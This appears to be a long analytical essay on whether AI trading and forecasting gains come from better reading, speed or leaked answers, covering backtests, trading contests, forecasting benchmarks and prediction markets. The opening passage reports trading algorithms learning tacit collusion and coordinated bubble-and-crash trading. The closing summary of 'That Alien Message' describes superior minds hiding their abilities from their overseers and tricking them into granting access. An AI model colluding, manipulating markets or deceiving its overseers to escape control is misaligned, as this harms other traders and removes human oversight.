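In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the Bloomberg columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say that there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is reasonable, and it matters legally because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent. Whatever the label, the programs in these simulations earn more than they would under competition, and the extra profit does not come from knowing more or reasoning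 better about the asset.

In the simulations, every program used the same algorithm with the same settings. The researchers write that this helps both forms of collusion but isn't strictly necessary. They acknowledge that a more advanced algorithm could break up the form that depends on the learning flaw, but argue that no firm would want to introduce one, since its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would disappear. This seems to overestimate the firms' self-control, because each could gain by upgrading first, the same temptation that makes ordinary cartels unstable.

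Language models may also behave differently from Q-learning programs. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, found that language models in a standard laboratory market generally priced the asset close to its fundamental value. The experiment wasn't designed to produce collusion, so it is only weak evidence that language models would compete.

More capable algorithms may find other ways to use market power. In a talk at the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) described simulated traders that plan ahead. They learn to buy aggressively together, which creates a bubble, and then sell together, which causes a crash. Their profit comes from the traders who buy from them near the top.

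A market maker with market power can earn more than an insider who knows exactly what the asset is worth. *Strategic Insider Trading Equilibrium with a Non-fiduciary Market Maker* (2019) shows this in a version of Kyle's model where the market maker can shift the price in its own favour instead of breaking even.

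## Do AI trading profits come from better reading, from speed or from leaked answers?

In Kyle's model, an insider's profit depends on how much she knows that the price doesn't yet reflect, not on how she found it out. A trading program might have such an advantage because it read the same documents better than other traders, or because it received the same news a moment sooner. In a test on past data, it may also have read what happened next, in which case it can make large profits in the test but lose money as soon as it trades for real.

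### Reading the same documents better

Ed deHaan, an accounting professor at Stanford, and three co-authors wanted to know how much more mutual funds could have earned from information that was public at the time. They built an "AI analyst", which Walsh (2025) describes in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*. It used 170 variables, from interest rates and credit ratings to the tone of companies' earnings calls. They trained it on market data from 1980 to 1990 to relate these variables to later returns, then had it revise the holdings of about 3,300 US funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020. LeCompte reports in *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* that they retrained it each year on all the data up to that point.

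Each quarter, the program sorted stocks into ten groups by predicted performance. Where it could, it swapped a fund's weaker holdings for similar stocks with better prospects. It sold the worst holdings and put the money into an index fund, which tracks the market. The researchers added up the gains for the quarter, restored the fund's real holdings and started again.

The human managers beat portfolios of similar stocks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter, and the program's changes added $17.1 million to that. Over the life of each fund, 93% of the revised portfolios did better than the manager's own. The program mostly relied on simple variables, such as a company's size and the value of its shares traded, but combined them in complicated ways. Any manager with the same data and enough computing power could have done this, so it counts as a reasoning advantage.

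*This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager* (McKenna, 2025) reports that DeHaan calls the study a thought experiment because no rival fund in it had the same technology. It also reports that the program improved most portfolios by making them less risky, replacing stocks it rated poorly with index funds. When the researchers let the program choose whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% into index funds. Some of the $17.1 million therefore comes from dropping the managers' bad picks, which takes much less skill than finding good ones.

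*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared a program with stock analysts, who publish forecasts of a share's price 12 months ahead. The program used company accounts, the text of regulatory filings, and industry and economic data, but not the analysts' own forecasts. Across about 820,000 forecasts from 2001 to 2018, the program's forecast was closer than the analyst's to the actual price 55.9% of the time. Alpha Architect gives 54.5% for the version of the paper published in 2024.

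Much of this narrow lead may come from bias in the analysts' forecasts. Analysts sometimes favour companies that are clients of their employer, or whose managers they want to keep talking to. Cao and colleagues trained another model to predict each analyst's error, then subtracted that error from the forecast. This raised the analysts' share of wins from 44.2% to 48.2%, closing 69% of the gap to an even 50%. An analyst who shades a forecast to please a client isn't aiming only for accuracy, so beating her is weak evidence of better reading. The published version of the paper may not support the 69% figure, though, since Alpha Architect's summary of it gives the program the same 54.5% win rate against corrected forecasts.

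In the 2022 draft, the program only tied with the most consistent analysts, those who had ranked in the better half in each of the previous five years. They beat it 49.9% of the time.

Analysts did better on companies that were small, thinly traded, in financial distress or rich in intangible assets such as research results. Accounts often leave out what matters most about such firms, and an analyst who knows the industry may have learned it elsewhere. The program did better when a company had published a lot of information. Adding the analysts' forecasts to the program's data produced a model that beat the original 55.8% of the time, so the forecasts contained something useful that the program hadn't found in public data.

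Profiting from good forecasts is harder. In the draft, buying the shares that the program rated above the analysts' forecasts and betting against the rest earned 0.75% to 1.14% a month after adjusting for risk. But many such profits come from shares that are expensive to trade. CUHK Business School's *The Limitations of Using Artificial Intelligence to Pick Stocks* describes a study of US shares from 1987 to 2017 by Avramov, Cheng and Metzker. Their machine-learning strategies earned 0.75% to 1.88% a month before trading costs. The payoff fell by 62% when they excluded the smallest companies, and by 80% when they excluded distressed companies around credit downgrades.

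Real funds show a smaller benefit. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026) measured how closely US funds' portfolio changes matched signals that a neural network computed from public data. The 10% of funds with the closest match outperformed the 10% with the weakest match by 2.4% to 3.0% a year, adjusted for risk. A good human stock picker might buy the same stocks, so this doesn't prove that the successful funds used machine learning.

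### Public facts that few people know

DeHaan attributes the money that fund managers missed to what he calls "processing frictions". Accounting researchers divide the work of using a disclosure into noticing that it exists, extracting the relevant facts, and working out what they mean for the company's value. Until somebody does all of this work, a fact can be legally public without investors knowing it or understanding what it means.

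Suppose a footnote in an annual report implies that a company is about to lose its largest customer. Finding and interpreting the footnote would take $5,000 of analysts' time, and trading on it would earn $3,000. No fund does the work, so the share price doesn't reflect the problem. A fund with a program that can do the work for $50 would make $2,950.

DeHaan and his co-authors use the same logic to estimate the cost. If a fund could have gained $17.1 million a quarter by hiring more analysts and buying more technology, and chose not to, the analysts and technology must have cost at least that much. McKenna reports that the average fund collected only $3.6 million a quarter in fees. But the estimate assumes that managers knew what they were missing. If they didn't, they may have passed up the gain out of ignorance, and the true cost may be lower than $17.1 million.

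Reading the footnote is a reasoning advantage, while a tip from the company's finance director would be an information advantage. If everyone had better computers, the footnote would soon be worthless, but the tip would be as valuable as before. Suzie Noh, one of deHaan's co-authors, told Walsh that if every investor used the AI analyst, much of its advantage would go away.

### Races between trading firms

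Some firms make money by reacting first to public facts that everyone interprets the same way. Suppose a firm is offering to sell shares at £10.00 when a price jump in a related market makes them worth £10.02. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while others rush to buy. The exchange processes messages in the order they arrive, so a tiny lead decides whether the firm cancels in time or a buyer gains two pence a share.

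Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange records that also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample was 2.2 billion messages about FTSE 350 shares, sent over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

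Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies. Races made up about 20% of trading volume. They most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, so a person who takes a quarter of a second to react is at least 25,000 times too slow. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses.

The average race was worth only half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Firms that lose money on outdated offers protect themselves by quoting everyone slightly worse prices. The estimated cost to investors is 0.5 basis points, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. They calculate that a market design without these races would cut the cost of trading immediately, known as the cost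 of liquidity, by 17%.

Winning these races requires fast equipment and a simple rule, not intelligence. A language model that needs one second to answer would be at least 100,000 times too slow. This kind of speed also cannot explain the stock-picking results, since deHaan's program traded once a quarter and the analysts' forecasts were for a year ahead.

Reading and speed are harder to separate when a program reads a filing in seconds and trades before people have finished reading it. One test would be to delay its orders by an hour, then by a day, and measure how much of the profit remained. Any profit lost with the one-hour delay would be due to speed.

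### How the answer gets into the test

Finance researchers usually test a trading strategy by running it on past prices, which is called backtesting. With a language model, this can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a researcher gives a model the news about the chipmaker Nvidia from a day in January 2023 and asks whether to buy its shares. The model's training text runs to October 2023, so it includes articles explaining why the shares soared that year. If the model recommends buying, it may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the January news, or it may have learned from the later articles that Nvidia went up. When the researcher repeats this for hundreds of days and adds up the simulated profits, the model can seem to be a great trader in either case.

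This error is called look-ahead leakage. The researcher can't fix it by removing later articles from the prompt, because the model has already learned from them. The leak gives the model an information advantage over everyone who traded on that day in 2023. Greycat won real money by seeing the other players' cards, but the model's advantage can't earn any, because nobody can go back and trade in 2023.

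Programs that learn only from earlier data avoid the worst of this problem, but later information can still affect their forecasts. Cao and colleagues' program made its first forecasts for 2001, yet the researchers drew some of its inputs from categories of return-predicting patterns in a 2020 paper. Their 2022 draft also describes training the program on every forecast from the previous three calendar years, together with the actual prices 12 months later. For a forecast made in January 2010, that would include forecasts from December 2009, whose outcomes nobody knew until December 2010. Unless the researchers left such cases out, the program's training data included prices from after the date of the forecast.

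### How much profit survives after the training cutoff

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse language-model traders do when they can't remember the outcome. They ran five published trading programs on shares in the Nasdaq-100 index and compared the results for April to September 2021 with those for July to December 2024. All five programs used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, so a stronger market can't explain why the programs did better in one of them.

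The programs' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above that of a safe investment by its volatility, were 51% to 62% lower. A 50% fall means, for example, that a return of 40% became 20%.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 a total of 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. The models scored an average of 85% on prices and 93% on how shares had reacted to particular events. They clearly remembered much that would help them in a backtest.

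Another experiment tested whether the trading programs used what they remembered. The researchers changed the inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with random ones, and checked whether the predictions changed. Between 69% and 82% stayed the same. This is consistent with recall, but a program that recommended buying regardless of what it read would also make the same predictions after the changes.

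The fall in returns has other possible causes. Two periods with similar market returns can differ in many other ways, and the programs' designers may have tuned them to suit earlier markets. Li and colleagues say the returns collapse to a statistical zero after the cutoff, but their own results are better than that. The table shows the total returns from holding each asset and from using three programs from July 2024 to June 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended.

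| Asset | Buy and hold | TradingAgents | HedgeAgents | FactFin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −3% | 13% | 16% | 37% |
| Nvidia | 28% | 59% | 54% | 71% |
| Tesla | 58% | 106% | 115% | 165% |
| BYD | 32% | 43% | 58% | 84% |
| Tencent | 37% | 43% | 66% | 81% |
| Bitcoin | 70% | 88% | 134% | 171% |

FactFin is the researchers' own attempt to prevent leakage. The language model writes the code for a trading rule rather than deciding what to buy, and the rule can use only the prices, news and other data supplied to it. The software then tries many variations and tests them on altered market histories, rejecting rules that keep making the same decisions when the inputs change. On average, 24% to 34% of FactFin's predictions for each asset stayed the same after such changes. These low figures are less impressive because FactFin selects its rules partly for a low score on this measure.

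Testing after the training cutoff prevents the model from remembering the outcome, but FactFin's designers could still have adjusted the system after seeing how it did. *Profit Mirage* appeared in October 2025, four months after the test period ended. Six assets over one year are also a very small sample, and five of them rose by more than 25%.

Another way to reduce leakage is to ask the model an easier question than which stocks will rise. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes University of Texas students who tested a language-model strategy that predicted Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly. Its performance dropped sharply just after the model's training cutoff. Sury's students instead use language models to score how managers speak on earnings calls, such as whether they hedge or contradict themselves, and separately test whether the scores predict anything. Sury acknowledges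 that some leakage remains. A model may call a statement evasive because it has read later articles about how the company misled investors.

### Live trading

The surest way to prevent leakage is to record the model's decisions before anyone knows the outcome. Chen and Pu (*Autonomous Market Intelligence*, 2026) have done this since April 2025 with the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies. After the market closes each day, a language model searches the web for news about each company and rates its shares from −5 to 5. The researchers then calculate the return from buying the 20 top-rated shares at the next morning's opening price and selling them a day later.

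By January 2026, this portfolio had gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. After adjusting for common sources of risk, it earned 0.184% a day more than expected, or about 46% a year. Trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of that. The model had no private information and traded far too slowly to profit from speed, so if the profit is real, it comes from better reading.

The estimate is very uncertain, however, because the daily figure is only 2.46 times its standard error, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 83% a year. The advantage also shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included shares beyond the top 20, and the model's lowest-rated shares did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is usually clear, while companies disguise bad news and social media adds noise. That is plausible, but a lucky run among the top 20 would produce the same pattern.

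Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, gives language models real money to trade. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the first season was meant to test whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. According to techntrek (2025), six models each received $10,000 and traded futures on six cryptocurrencies from October 17 to November 3, 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

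| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The next round used US technology stocks. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* dates it from November 20 to December 3, 2025. Each of eight models entered four contests with different instructions, again with $10,000 for each attempt. ThinkAdvisor reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 had the best result and made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

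In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web, use more data and think for longer. The models in the 2025 rounds are now at least a year old, so their losses are weak evidence of what current models could do.

### Why two weeks is too short

Qwen's gain of 22% could easily have been luck. The six cryptocurrency results had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. If six traders had no skill and their results varied that much around an average of zero, each would have about a 26% chance of gaining 22% or more. If their results were also independent, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one of them gained that much.

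The Sharpe ratio gives a more general way to see the problem. A trader's expected profit grows in proportion to time, but the typical size of her lucky and unlucky swings grows only with its square root. Her average profit divided by its standard error therefore comes to about

annual Sharpe ratio × √(years of trading)

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they believe in a trader's skill. A trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good, needs about four years to get there. After 17 days, the same trader can expect a t-statistic of only 0.2. Reaching 2 in that time would take a Sharpe ratio above 9.

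More trades don't necessarily provide more evidence of skill. Qwen's 1,418 trades would be nearly that many separate tests only if they were unrelated, and a model that keeps buying technology stocks in a single fortnight is mostly repeating the same bet. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others in the first season, while Claude rarely did. Over a fortnight, Claude's habit would improve its results if prices rose and worsen them if prices fell, however well it reasoned.

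The losses are somewhat more informative than the wins, because a short contest can show that a model trades too much but can't show that the winner trades well. If each of the 32 stock-trading results had an even and independent chance of being profitable, six or fewer would be profitable about once in 3,700 tries. The real odds are much less extreme, because the same eight models traded similar shares over the same days, so the results weren't independent. But trading costs add up whichever way prices move. If 1,418 trades each involved a fifth of the account and cost 0.1% of the amount traded, costs alone would consume about 28% of the money.

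ThinkAdvisor also cites the blog Flat Circle's comparison of 11 trading contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Luck alone would usually produce a profitable winner. If eight models each had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 255 times in 256.

Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same models to do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better ways of placing orders. They would have more information and lower costs there, so their profits would reflect their reasoning even less directly. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, sees no lasting advantage in any of the trading bots he tracks. But he points out that anyone whose language model started making money would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and public contests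 would then miss the most successful traders.

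## Can AI forecasters beat experts and prediction markets using public information?

Forecasting contests are easier to interpret than trading results. A trader's profit depends on fees, on what the price already reflects and on who takes the other side, but a forecaster's score depends on the probability she states and on what happens. She can therefore do well even if nobody else makes a mistake. Organisers can also limit everyone to public facts, although an AI can read far more of them in an hour than a person can.

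### The Brier score

Most contests use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts rates and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

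Exaggerating a forecast makes its average score worse. If 70% is the right probability, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30 (lower is better). Nobody with the same facts could average better than 0.21 on questions like this one. Scores therefore depend on how uncertain the questions are as well as on skill, so a comparison is most reliable when both sides answered the same questions.

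### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems answer questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. The institute compares the systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts.

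In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Language models had already overtaken the median public forecast, which had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

By July 2026, AI systems had almost closed the remaining gap with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than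 with an AI lead.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to comparing constantly improving AI systems with a human baseline that had not been updated since 2024. A bigger problem than the baseline's age is probably that the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. The AI systems answered later questions, up to about 3,000 each.

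ForecastBench handles this by subtracting the market price's Brier score on each market question. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, Dominus (2026) calculates that superforecasters beat the price by 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system beat it by 0.022, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The 0.005 difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had an easier mix of questions and found almost no effect.

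Participants can see a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can do fairly well by copying it. The table shows how much copying helps on ForecastBench's index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better.

| Forecast on market questions | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own simple AI forecasters, without the price | 51.5 |
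| The same, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were reliably worse than the market price, so most would have done better by copying it. None was reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Their results are stronger evidence of skill than if Dominus had picked the best two entries afterwards, because other people had singled them out before the tests were run.

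### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the site's early 2026 contest, in which ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions. The opposing team was the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. For most questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

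The bot team's score on a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of 0 means a tie. If the professionals gave 66% to something that happened and the bots gave 60%, the bots scored 100 × ln(0.60/0.66) = −9.5.

The table adds the summer results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last interval is a rough conversion of the published p-value.

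| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about a 49% chance when the professional forecasters gave it 60%. In summer 2026, the bots gave it 59.8% on the same comparison. The uncertainty interval for the summer result allows for a modest lead by either side, but not one as large as the professionals' average leads in 2024 and 2025.

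The best individual forecasters were still human. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Expanding the bot team to all 274 bots didn't improve its score, which was −12.1.

Professionals and bots compete under different conditions in these contests. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had to answer in the last 90 minutes, when the news was freshest.

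A better-controlled comparison in the same tournament tested the effect of longer reasoning. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. Both bots in each pair had the same instructions and underlying model, but one was set to reason for longer, and that bot won in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, longer reasoning raised the average score against other Metaculus bots from 4.6 to 11.3. All the bots answered the same questions, so the eight wins are not fully independent, but extra information probably doesn't explain them.

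Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. Before the contest ended, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot called laertes was in first place on August 20, 2026, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

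By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as accurately as superforecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that they equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, though the direct comparisons are stronger evidence that they equal them than that they beat them. He also says that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

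### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

A year earlier, the hedge fund Bridgewater reported that its system had matched superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which ten AI agents separately search the news and estimate a probability. A supervising agent looks for points where they disagree, searches further to settle them, and changes the average forecast only if it is highly confident in the change.

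The last step corrects for language models' tendency to forecast too close to 50%. The system converts the forecast into odds and raises them to the power √3, or about 1.73. This turns a 70% forecast (odds of 2.33 to 1) into 81% (odds of about 4.3 to 1). On one set of questions, this adjustment alone lowered the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108.

| Questions | Number | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Public | Market price |
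|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.145 | |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.151 | |
| Market questions from ForecastBench | 76 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Actively traded prediction markets | 1,610 | 0.126 | | | 0.111 |
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.100 | | | 0.111 |

None of the differences between AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters is statistically significant. Superforecasters can also hedge too much, and the table gives the scores for their uncorrected forecasts. When Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to those forecasts, AIA Forecaster still scored slightly better.

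The system did worse than the price in actively traded markets, where it would be most useful to an investor. But when Alur and colleagues combined the two forecasts, giving about two-thirds of the weight to the price and one-third to the AI, the combination scored 0.106, better than either alone.

A less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one when the two are averaged, if their errors differ. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them chances of 90% and 50%, and the AI gave them 50% and 90%. Each has an average squared error of (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. Averaging the forecasts gives 70% for both events and reduces the error to 0.09. If the AI had only copied the market, averaging would have changed nothing, so an improvement suggests that the AI contributes something missing from the price.

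Mixing the AI's forecasts with market prices could improve accuracy even if the forecasts contain no new information about the events. If market prices were too extreme, mixing them with anything more cautious would help, even a constant 50%. Comparing the AI with that constant would show how much of the gain comes from the AI's judgment. The 1,610 questions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 322 markets with five forecast dates each, and a single surprise can affect all five forecasts for a market.

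On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, seeing the market price improved AIA Forecaster's score from 0.085 to 0.075. Even without seeing the price, the system beat the price's own score of 0.097, though on a small sample. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing on these questions, where the combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075. But their other results show that the system had already seen the price when it scored 0.075.

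The system's accuracy on current events depends mostly on finding the right facts. Without a search tool, it scored 0.361 in the live markets, much worse than if it had forecast 50% every time. A language model whose training ended months ago starts with less information about current events than anyone who reads a newspaper, and good reasoning doesn't make up for it.

### The 2024 claim and the leaks in forecasting tests

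In September 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that the bot scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, while the site's human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). If a forecaster gives one event a 90% chance, their average score over 177 questions will be 0.0045 higher if the event doesn't happen than if it does. That difference is more than twice the bot's lead.

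The bot was ahead only because the researchers had corrected its hedging, and they did not apply the same correction to the crowd. Without the correction, the bot's score was 0.0999. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster, tried the bot on other questions and could not reproduce the result. Critics also suspected look-ahead leakage, both from the model's training data and from articles that Google had dated too early.

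Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how hard such leaks are to prevent. They searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. An article's appearance in search results can therefore reveal information about later events, even if the article itself contains none.

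The choice of questions can also leak answers. A researcher who builds questions from 2025 news will probably leave out a company that shut down in 2024, because reporters wrote little about it in 2025. A forecaster asked about a company's 2025 sales can therefore guess that it survived. Similarly, if a test includes only settled questions and one asks whether two countries will sign a treaty by 2040, the answer must be yes, because "no" can't be confirmed until 2040.

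Alur and colleagues checked for leaks more carefully than most. They estimated that 1.65% of their search results revealed information from after the forecast date, and removing every suspicious response barely changed the score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Their automatic checker missed nine of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample, so some leaks probably remained. Leaks were impossible in the test on 64 live markets, and AIA Forecaster did well there, but 64 markets are too few to show whether it was better than the market price. The more recent ForecastBench and Metaculus results are stronger evidence because they rest on many more forecasts made in advance.

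### Who profits in prediction markets?

People on a prediction market trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 43 cents implies a 43% chance of the event. Traders can also profit without forecasting anything. Suppose one of three candidates must win an election, and their contracts cost 50, 30 and 17 cents. A program that buys all three pays 97 cents and is certain to receive $1.

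This is called arbitrage. It doesn't require predicting who will win, but it rewards speed, because the first buyers push the prices back up to a total of $1. In 2025, Saguillo and colleagues estimated in Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest that traders had made about $40 million from such mispricing in roughly a year on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets.

Better judgment can also make money. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 US Senate races on the day before the November election. Superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket's prices scored 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat won the uncalled race in Alaska. If the Republican won, they would be 0.108 and 0.130. In Iowa, superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance of winning, while a contract on that outcome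 cost 43 cents. If 52% was right, each contract was worth 9 cents more than its price.

Democrats won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and in each race the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than the market did. These three races account for about three-quarters of the superforecasters' lead. They may reflect one good judgment about the national mood rather than three separate ones, so the 16 races are closer to a handful of independent tests.

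The AIA Forecaster results suggest how much an AI's judgment might be worth to a trader. If the combined forecast is well calibrated, its lead over the market price, 0.111 − 0.106 = 0.005, equals the average squared difference between the two. The typical difference is then √0.005, or about 7 cents per $1 contract. A trader could therefore profit from an AI that is less accurate than the market if she combines its forecast with the market price instead of relying on the forecast alone. But the 7 cents doesn't account for fees or for how her own orders would move the price.

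Some traders profit because they know something that nobody could work out from public information. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a surprise raid. In April, US prosecutors charged a soldier involved in the operation with using classified information to bet on it in advance. They allege that he made about $400,000 on Polymarket.

Suppose public facts supported a 5% chance of Maduro's removal that month. A forecaster who said 5% would have reasoned well but scored 0.90 when it happened, close to the worst possible score. A better forecaster might have said 15%, because the United States had been gathering warships in the Caribbean. But only someone who knew the plan could have had good reason to be nearly certain.

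An AI could still infer part of what an insider knows by watching the market. Polymarket's trades are public, and a new account that bets thousands of dollars on an unlikely event may belong to an insider. It may also belong to a reckless gambler, and an insider will already have bought at the lower price by the time the AI notices the bet.

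## What do these wins tell us about other domains?

AI programs are far ahead of the best people in chess and clearly ahead in Stratego, but about level with them in forecasting. A new domain could resemble any of these. Three widely read essays offer ways to guess which one it will resemble. They disagree mostly about how much people overlook in the evidence they already have.

### Getting more from the same evidence

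In the parable *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars start to brighten and dim, one each second, and transmit 4,194,304 bits over about seven weeks. Another batch arrives ten years later. Scientists eventually work out that the bits depict objects in a universe with five dimensions of space, and they infer much of its physics. The senders are slow-witted aliens whose first lesson is the word "rock". Within three of the aliens' days, humans study them, talk them into granting internet access and trick one into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines.

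Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He accepts that one more bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that it gives no information about anything with which it is uncorrelated. But 20 bits can single out one possibility in a million, and a webcam picture contains millions of bits, though many are redundant. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of video.

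The humans in the story don't win by reasoning alone, though. Three alien days are half a billion years to them, so they have a huge advantage in speed. They also hide how clever they are from the aliens, who never suspect it.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, replies that the pictures contain too little evidence. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. In a video of them falling, neither visibly moves toward the other, which looks like evidence against Newton's idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls and a delicate balance, shielded from draughts, to measure such an attraction. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took even finer measurements, such as the bending of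 starlight near the Sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

Some readers replied that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory to someone who knows the mathematics of curved space well, so an ideal reasoner would consider both theories. The physicist conceded that someone who knew everything Einstein did could call relativity simpler, but not someone who had seen only three pictures.

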